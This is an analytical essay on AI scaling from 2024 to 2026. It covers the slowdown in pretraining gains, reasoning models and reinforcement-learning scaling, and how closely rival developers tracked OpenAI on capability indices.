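The first article, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, concerned Orion, OpenAI's next large model, and added that Google had met similar difficulties. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) says that employees who tried Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but that the gain was smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was not reliably better at programming, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that it might cost more to run.

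Bloomberg followed with an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had finished its initial training in September and did badly on coding questions unlike those it had trained on, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it with. Three people said that Google's next Gemini fell short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

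Nearly all these sources were anonymous. The exception was Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reports that he told Reuters the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He was also promoting SSI's alternative approach, which he declined to describe.

OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted "there is no wall" on X, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024). Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* points out that Altman seemed to deny what the reports implied more than what they claimed. In Time's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the company had seen no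 signs of "deviations from scaling laws". Amodei called the laws empirical regularities and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain.

Accounts of Claude 3.5 Opus conflict. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had scaled as expected and that Anthropic had withheld it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, Amodei wrote that no larger model was involved in training Sonnet. Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus, so outsiders can't check how good it was.

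### A smaller step was what the law predicted

Anthropic's statement and Bloomberg's article could both be true, because a model can follow the loss curve exactly and still disappoint the people who paid for it. The table uses the corrected version of DeepMind's formula and Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter for every model except GPT-3, whose actual figures are public.

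| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed (trillions) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 | 2.01 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 27 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| A hundred times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 84 | 1.85 | 0.02 |

If Orion used about ten times GPT-4's compute, the formula predicts about a quarter of the improvement in loss from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Much of that earlier improvement came from training the model on enough text, a gain that a developer can make only once. Anyone who expected another jump of the same size was extrapolating from earlier products rather than from the scaling curve.

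The formula can't explain everything in the reports. It has no term for a shortage of code, for example, and the person who spoke about Opus had presumably allowed for its size.

### One plan or one supply of text

In *The AI Wall*, Siegler found it most interesting that OpenAI's competitors all seemed to be hitting the same wall at once. They may have been following the same plan, each attempting the next large increase in scale after GPT-4, or they may have run short of the same training data, since there is only one public web. Hu and Tong write that models had used up all the easily accessible data.

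Rival developers would run short of training data at similar times even if some had much more text than others. Under DeepMind's rule, the number of tokens a model needs grows with the square root of compute, so a company with twice as much good text as its rival can use four times as much compute before it runs short. At the historical pace of growth in compute, it would reach that point only about a year after its rival.

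But a data limit affects only developers whose budgets are large enough to reach it, so this explanation still works only if rivals had spent similar amounts by 2024. Hu and Tong also mention hardware failures and power shortages, which any company building a very large cluster might meet. The timing also matched less closely than the headlines suggest. Orion finished its initial training in September, and Anthropic had removed references to 3.5 Opus from parts of its website by October. The articles appeared in the same week partly because reporters follow one another's stories.

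Developers tried to generate more text. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained Orion partly on output from GPT-4 and o1, its new reasoning model. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that employees found this made Orion too similar to earlier models. Still, the shortage of text did not stop progress entirely. In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind posted that the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any his team had seen, and credited improvements in both pretraining and later training.

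The episode is better evidence that developers faced the same constraints than that they took their plans from a published law. Companies that had never read a scaling paper would also have run short of training text if they had spent as much.

### GPT-4.5 and the smaller run after it

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices he gives for GPT-4o. He also quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said the company had to spread the training run across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

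Opinions differ on whether GPT-4.5 was a failure. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta had released them all within eight months, so its methods should have changed little in that time. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, or slightly better. The test relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute and on a trend from another company's models, but its result agrees with the calculation from DeepMind's formula.

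Customers could buy better results elsewhere for less money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this a disaster. On 14 April, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers because its new GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks and was much cheaper and faster. Developer access ended on 14 July, less than five months after GPT-4.5 launched.

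GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was concentrating on training after pretraining. OpenAI disclosed neither figure, so this is an estimate.

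It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, and estimates the company's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned how to scale post-training productively. So OpenAI was still buying compute, but the size of its largest pretraining run had become a poor guide to how much it was spending or what it would release.

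### What the o1 charts showed

OpenAI had announced its alternative two months before the reports about Orion. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers.

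The gains were largest in mathematics and science:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH, contest problems | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The post includes two charts of AIME accuracy. Accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI uses for RL in the first, and with the compute the finished model uses on each problem (test-time compute) in the second. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and neither shows amounts of compute.

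Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains why charts with a logarithmic compute axis make inference scaling look better than it is. Each equal step along that axis multiplies the compute, so a steady rise in accuracy requires exponentially more of it. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, for instance, then adding 30 points takes 100 times as much and adding 45 takes 1,000 times as much. The laws for pretraining have the same property, but a developer pays for pretraining once and for test-time compute with every question.

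OpenAI did report how o1's AIME score rose with more attempts per problem. The model averaged 74% with a single attempt, 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Going from 74% to 93% therefore took at least 1,000 times as much compute, or about 6 points for each factor of ten. These figures don't give the slope of the charts, because trying many times is a different use of compute from thinking for longer.

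Outside researchers had already published laws for repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (July 2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They found that it roughly follows

−log(coverage) = α·k^−β

where α and β are positive constants. OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding score has the same form, with compute in place of k. One DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The result is useful mainly where a program can recognise the right answer, as with code that must pass tests. Elsewhere, a developer still has to pick the right attempt from the 250.

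A month before OpenAI released o1, Charlie Snell, working with researchers at Google DeepMind, showed that a small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model 14 times its size on problems the small model already sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, pretraining was the better use of compute. At least some people at Google therefore understood the trade-off before OpenAI published its charts.

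### The replies

Rivals answered o1 much faster than they had answered GPT-3:

| Developer | Model | Announced | Weeks after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| xAI | Grok 3, with a reasoning mode | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

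Most of these models came out too early to be explained by DeepSeek's R1 paper. Google released its model a month before the paper, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet only five weeks after it, which left little time to copy a method and finish a product. Five people had told Hu and Tong in November that researchers at Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were working on their own versions of o1's technique. Some may have started before o1 appeared, since Reuters had reported on OpenAI's project in July under its code name, Strawberry.

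The new method's low initial cost better explains the speed. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on this kind of RL, so going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies that had strong pretrained models could produce good reasoning models before the leaders' larger budgets began to matter.

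### What DeepSeek made public

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and explained how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek started with its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems that a program could check, such as mathematics questions with a known answer and code that had to pass tests. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. Each answer i earned a reward r_i, and the training procedure compared it with the rest of its group:

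advantage_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 right ones earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The procedure then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. DeepSeek did not need people to grade the reasoning or a second large model to judge it.

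This training alone, without worked examples to imitate, raised the 2024 AIME score of R1-Zero, an experimental version, from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1 itself, which also learned from some examples, scored 79.8%, about the same as o1. DeepSeek also described two methods that had failed, which could save a competitor as much work as the description of the successful one.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the pretrained model sometimes solves. OpenAI's coding forecast had a similar limit. Better pretraining lets the model solve more problems at least some of the time, so the two kinds of training complement each other even though they compete for the same chips.

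DeepSeek reported in a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that the additional training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at rental prices. That was about 5% of the GPU-hours spent on DeepSeek-V3. The paper still contained no scaling law. It plotted R1-Zero's accuracy against training steps in a single run, so nobody could use it to calculate how ten times the compute would affect another model.

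OpenAI had shown that RL could produce a much better reasoner, and DeepSeek had published a recipe. These results gave rivals reason to think that spending on RL was unlikely to be wasted, but they didn't indicate how much to spend, as the pretraining laws had. Sutskever made a similar distinction about future breakthroughs in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He said that a company's release would show others that something different is possible, "and that is information", but would not make clear how to do it.

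### A law with a ceiling

The first large public attempt at a law for RL came 13 months after o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, including versions of those published by DeepSeek and other developers. They fitted the share of held-out problems a model solves, R, with

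R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the score the recipe would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B controls how quickly the score rises with compute.

To take an example with invented numbers, if R₀ is 30%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model solves 45% at C_mid. Ten times as much compute brings it to 57%, and another factor of ten to only 59.7%. A power law for loss also flattens towards a floor, but over many more orders of magnitude of compute.

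Khatri and colleagues found that some choices, such as how to weight the answers when averaging them, mostly changed compute efficiency (B), so a developer could make up for a poor choice with more compute. Other choices changed the performance ceiling (A), which more compute could not raise. Some recipes also looked better in short runs but finished worse. A company that copied a rival's method after a short trial could therefore pick one with a low ceiling, unless it fitted the whole curve.

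To test extrapolation, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted a curve to the first half of the run, which closely predicted the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 45,000. Both tests made predictions beyond the fitted data, but they extrapolated compute by factors of only about two and three, compared with 3,800 for Llama 3 405B and at least 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. The main test problems were also mathematics questions similar to those used in training. A developer deciding whether to spend ten times as much on RL for office work could learn from the paper how to run the experiment but couldn't use it to predict the result.

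### How much RL compute a gain needs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the laboratories' own charts to estimate how much RL compute is needed to improve performance. The logarithmic compute axes on o1's charts have no units, but they still show ratios. Accuracy rose about half as steeply with RL compute as with test-time compute. Multiplying test-time compute by 100 raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, so at half the slope, the same gain would need 10,000 times as much RL compute.

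Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that matching the effect of 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Ord had estimated that matching a given increase in test-time compute takes the square of that increase in RL compute. He concluded that RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to give the boost that 100 times more pretraining once gave.

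These estimates rest on a few charts, mostly about mathematics contests, and assume that the slopes stay the same outside them. Khatri and colleagues showed that a better training recipe could change the slope. Ord's argument is therefore more secure about the direction of the effect than about its order of magnitude.

RL compute was growing very fast when the charts appeared. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that it increased about tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. Epoch AI calculated that if developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, and its growth would then slow to the general rate of about four times a year. At that slower rate, Ord's factor of 10,000 would take six to seven years.

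Growth slows because a company can increase a small part of its budget cheaply but not a large one:

| RL's share of training compute | Total training compute after ten times as much RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.9 times as much |
| 50% | 5.5 times as much |

xAI announced in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. DeepSeek, by contrast, described its V3.2 model in December as having a budget for later training of just over 10% of the cost of pretraining. So some developers had used up the cheap increases by the end of 2025 and others had not. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) argues that parity would make further large increases prohibitively expensive. That is roughly right, although at parity ten times the RL costs 5.5 times the total, not the tenfold increase given there.

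### Sutskever's low-risk investment

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said the whole industry had scaled up pretraining because companies knew that combining more data and compute in a larger network would produce a better model. He called this a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", compared with telling researchers to find something. He said that "everyone started to do the same thing" as a result, and that there were soon more companies than ideas.

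Ganguli and colleagues had made a similar argument about investment in 2022. Sutskever added the claim that a reliable recipe made rivals alike. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist when it published the 2020 laws, so he was well placed to know how that laboratory made its decisions. But he gave no example of another company changing its budget because of a published curve, and he credited both GPT-3 and the laws with persuading people.

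He considers that period over because the supply of text is finite. He thinks a 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. RL is riskier than pretraining because developers must choose what to train on, whereas in pretraining they trained on everything. He has heard that every company has teams inventing new RL tasks, and they sometimes take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on. RL also yields little learning for the compute it uses, since a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single grade.

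If he is right about RL, rivals should become less alike, because each would choose its training tasks privately instead of all of them training on the web. Rivals' quick responses to o1 suggest the opposite, but they came in the first months, when almost any sensible choice of mathematics and coding problems gave large gains.

There are reasons to discount some of Sutskever's account. His source for the remark that companies now spend more on RL than on pretraining was what people say on Twitter. He told Reuters in 2024 that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, but told Patel a year later that it had run from 2020 to 2025. He also benefits, as a founder of SSI, if investors believe that ideas matter more than compute. SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

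Sutskever narrowed the claim within days. He wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). His objection concerned what scaling could ultimately achieve, so a company could accept it and still pay for a larger training run because the next model would sell.

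Others replied that scaling had only become broader. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued this in December 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He granted that larger models had been gaining less on hard benchmarks, but thought that progress had, if anything, sped up once test-time compute was also counted. John D. Cook's blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the company puts about half of its effort into scaling. Cook recalls that some people already felt around the time of GPT-4's release that something more was needed, and notes that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since.

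By 2026 the laboratories were defending pretraining in its own right. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that it was still giving Anthropic gains. He said RL scaled the same way, with scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time, but he gave no compute figures. Bengio and colleagues, who were not selling a product, agreed that month that more compute for initial training still improves models, though they attributed a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied afterward.

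A developer in 2026 therefore had several curves to plan with, but most of them did not include cost. DeepMind's formula divides a budget between parameters and text, and the curve from Khatri and colleagues describes one RL recipe at a time. A company could not use either to decide how to divide its money between pretraining, RL and test-time compute, so two rivals who accepted both could still reasonably build very different models.

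## 2023 to 2026: how close together the developers actually were

Rival developers can reach the same level of capability at about the same time even if they divide their money differently, and release dates show how often they have. The fullest comparison is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number for each model. GPT-4 scores 126, o1 143 and GPT-5 150.

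### How long rivals took to match OpenAI

For each OpenAI model, the table shows when six other developers first released a model that scored at least as high, based on Epoch AI's June 2026 scores. The figures in brackets are months after OpenAI's release.

| Developer | GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | o1 (17 December 2024) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 29 Feb 2024 (11.6) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 (5.1) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 (6.0) |
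| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 May 2024 (14.0) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 (3.2) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 (3.4) |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 Jul 2024 (16.3) | Muse Spark, 8 Apr 2026 (15.7) | Muse Spark, 8 Apr 2026 (8.0) |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B, 19 Sep 2024 (18.2) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 Jul 2025 (7.2) | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 (9.4) |
| xAI | Grok-2, 12 Dec 2024 (21.0) | Grok 4, 9 Jul 2025 (6.7) | Grok 4.20, 17 Feb 2026 (6.4) |
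| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 26 Dec 2024 (21.5) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 29 Sep 2025 (9.4) | Not by mid-June 2026 (over 10) |
| Median delay | 17.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The typical delay in matching OpenAI's models fell from 17 months to seven and then stayed there, although four of the six rivals in the table took slightly longer to match GPT-5 than o1. The delay fell even though OpenAI withheld the size and training compute of all three models. OpenAI had earlier published GPT-3's size and token count, and other developers still took more than a year to train dense models as large.

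Secrecy may have lengthened these delays, but nobody knows how long rivals would have taken if OpenAI had published everything. DeepSeek also explained in January 2025 how to train a reasoning model, which may have shortened the later delays for other developers.

Each date is the latest possible, because Epoch AI has not scored every version of every model. xAI announced Grok-2 in August 2024, four months before the version in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.4 points of matching GPT-5 after less than four months, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 0.3 after eight and a half. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a range of 121 to 133. If its true score were 122, Meta would have matched it with Llama 3 70B in April 2024, after 13 months instead of 16.

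Part of the fall in delays is arithmetic. The best score rose by only 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A developer 5 points behind the leader is therefore about 18 months behind at the earlier pace, but between three and four months behind at the later one. The distances in points tell a less tidy story:

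| Points behind OpenAI's best model | End of 2023 | 7 August 2025 | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Google | 9.1 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 12.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| xAI | – | 2.9 | 7.0 |

By June 2026, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, but Google and xAI were further behind than when GPT-5 came out ten months earlier. Over those ten months, DeepSeek's gap grew from 8 points to 12 and Alibaba's from 5 to 8. Rivals have been reaching OpenAI's old scores sooner mainly because everyone has been improving faster, not because the whole field has moved closer to the leader.

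### How often the lead changed

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The longest was o1's, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier when it launched, and that competition has become much fiercer since, with smaller and more frequent jumps.

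The seven-week figure overstates the competition between companies, because about half of the changes at the top were one OpenAI model replacing another. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led consecutively for a total of 194 days, and four more of its models, from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, led consecutively from April to November 2025. OpenAI held first place for roughly four-fifths of the time between Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, and Anthropic and Google held it for the rest. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

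The developers were closest together in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, recorded four launches between 8 and 16 July: Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Six developers then had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. The top three models were Claude Fable 5 with 60, GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 and Kimi K3 with 57.

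By September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch AI's range for a single recent model is often more than 10 points wide, so a two-point lead is close to a tie.

Developers that let anyone download their models were a little further back. Their models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. Epoch AI puts the recent lag at 8 points. In cyber capabilities, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023,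 with gaps that Epoch AI measured at between four and 14 months.

More developers were also training models on the scale of GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models from 12 developers as trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold. It estimated that 16 models, from eight developers, had used at least as much compute as GPT-4.

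### A regression on 809 models

Release dates can't show whether the developers got there by the same route. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of each company's methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder form of MMLU. They calculated each model's training compute, C, as 6ND and fitted

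ln[y / (1 − y)] = constant + 0.79·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, so the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times the compute multiplies those odds by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a score of 30% to 49%.

Mertens and colleagues divided the sample into three periods, and the period term is the same for all models released in the same period. It represents progress shared by the whole field. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, measures how much better or worse one company's models do than their compute and release date would predict. Each of the ten main developers has its own term, while other developers are grouped by size, with one term per group. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

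Mertens and colleagues converted these terms into the amount of extra compute that would have the same effect. The term for models released from July 2024 onward is 0.69 higher than the term for those released before October 2023, so a developer in the earlier period needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times as much compute for the same score.

The same calculation gives each developer a factor relative to the small developers in the sample, from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The leading laboratories are much closer together. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have factors between 9 and 13, although the margins of error are so wide that the regression can't reliably distinguish any of the three from a small developer. Models from the same company also vary a great deal. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its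 compute as one at the 10th.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between companies explain 14%, shared progress explains less than that, and 47% is specific to individual models. These shares come from adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit.

The better-known figure, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the latest, GPT-4.5, and worked out how much each term contributed to each model's score. Compute's share rose from 77% to 88%. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B. Compute contributed 2.9 to that difference, shared progress 0.7 and company differences 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because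 GPT-4.5 scored much lower than its compute predicted.

Methods mattered more for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and shared and company methods contributed about equally. (Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training it to imitate the original, and the figure leaves out the cost of that larger model.)

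### How much depends on GPT-4.5

OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and outside estimates vary widely. Mertens and colleagues use 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP, which they calculated from the website LifeArchitect.ai's estimates of the model's parameters and tokens. Epoch AI's 2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25, and its 2026 data gives 3.8 × 10^26. The highest of these estimates is more than 60 times the lowest.

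The next table shows the portion of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 that compute would explain under each estimate, with everything else in the regression unchanged. The last column replaces the coefficient of 0.79 with 0.47, which Mertens and colleagues found when they studied only the larger models from the main developers.

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | Share explained, all models' coefficient | Share explained, larger models' coefficient |
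|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 115% | 68% |
| 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI, 2026) | 83% | 49% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI, 2025) | 59% | 35% |

Compute probably explains a large part of the improvement, but "80 to 90%" is far more precise than the data allow.

Mertens and colleagues knew that these inputs were uncertain and repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the latest period, and they report that compute is still the dominant cause of progress at the frontier. But they put DeepSeek-V3's compute at about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10^24. Counting all 671 billion parameters of this mixture-of-experts model, instead of the 37 billion active ones, would produce a gap of about that size. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would explain about a quarter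 of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. Counting all the parameters would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why it has the lowest factor of the ten developers.

The sample has other limits. About 770 of the 809 models are entries on a public leaderboard and share only 211 base models, so the sample provides far fewer than 809 independent tests. The study also stops in March 2025. It leaves out reasoning models because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute those used while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. On MATH Level 5, the hardest contest problems, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models was much wider.

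The shared gain also stopped growing partway through the sample. The period term is 0.70 for models released between October 2023 and June 2024, and 0.69 for those released in the following nine months. This might be because companies were learning less from one another as publication declined, but the study's figures can't settle the question because they exclude reasoning, the most important new method of that time.

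### Why the importance of compute is not evidence of a common plan

The regression by Mertens and colleagues measures how compute affects model performance, but it doesn't show why companies bought the compute. If no developer had ever read a scaling law, and each had simply spent as much on chips as its investors allowed, companies with more money would still have trained better models, and Mertens and colleagues would have found much the same coefficient for compute.

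A test of the published laws would need to compare developers who knew about them with developers who didn't, or models from before publication with models from after. The sample, which begins in October 2022, allows neither comparison. By then, OpenAI's law had been public for almost three years and DeepMind's for seven months.

Published scaling laws could still have made executives and investors more willing to pay for large training runs. If that was the main reason the race was close, companies that knew the laws and had the money should have stayed near the front, and those with far less compute should have fallen well behind. Several developers did not fit this pattern.

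### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta had money and a scaling law of its own, and it matched GPT-4's score with Llama 3 405B in July 2024. The following April, it released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 days earlier, and that model scored 12 points higher. Meta did not match o1 until it released Muse Spark in April 2026. Knowing how loss falls with compute evidently did not help Meta enough with the reasoning methods its rivals were adopting.

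Mistral, a much smaller French company, matched GPT-4 one day after Meta. By May 2025 its Mistral Medium 3 was also 12 points behind the leader. The two companies had very different budgets but fell about equally far behind, so lack of money alone doesn't explain the gap either.

xAI is the best example of a late entrant that caught up by spending. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147, the same as OpenAI's o3 from April. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4. A company with money, chips and experienced staff could evidently reach the frontier in about two years. Published laws may have made such a bet look safer, but so did the success of ChatGPT.

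DeepSeek came close with far less compute. These models all appeared within six weeks of one another:

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |

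The largest compute estimate is about 100 times the smallest, but the scores are within about 4 points of each other. The ranges of the scores overlap, so we can't tell from the index which model was best. The four companies had made very different investments, but someone looking only at the scores and dates would conclude that they had made the same investment at the same time.

GPT-4.5 was not far ahead of R1, largely because DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason and OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 that way. Developers planning only from the published scaling laws for pretraining would have expected GPT-4.5 to have a large lead.

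Moonshot also moved close to the leaders, starting from further behind. In July 2025 its Kimi K2, trained with an estimated 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, was about 7 points behind the best model on the ECI. A year later, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot took much of Kimi K2's design from DeepSeek's published work, so this is a case of publication bringing rivals closer together, though they shared architecture and training methods more than a scaling curve.

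### Chips, copying and the laws

The shared supply of chips explains part of the timing, since no developer can train a larger model before it has the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so every large buyer could expand at a similar rate. But Google, which was the quickest to match both o1 and GPT-5, trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, so Nvidia's delivery dates can't explain its timing.

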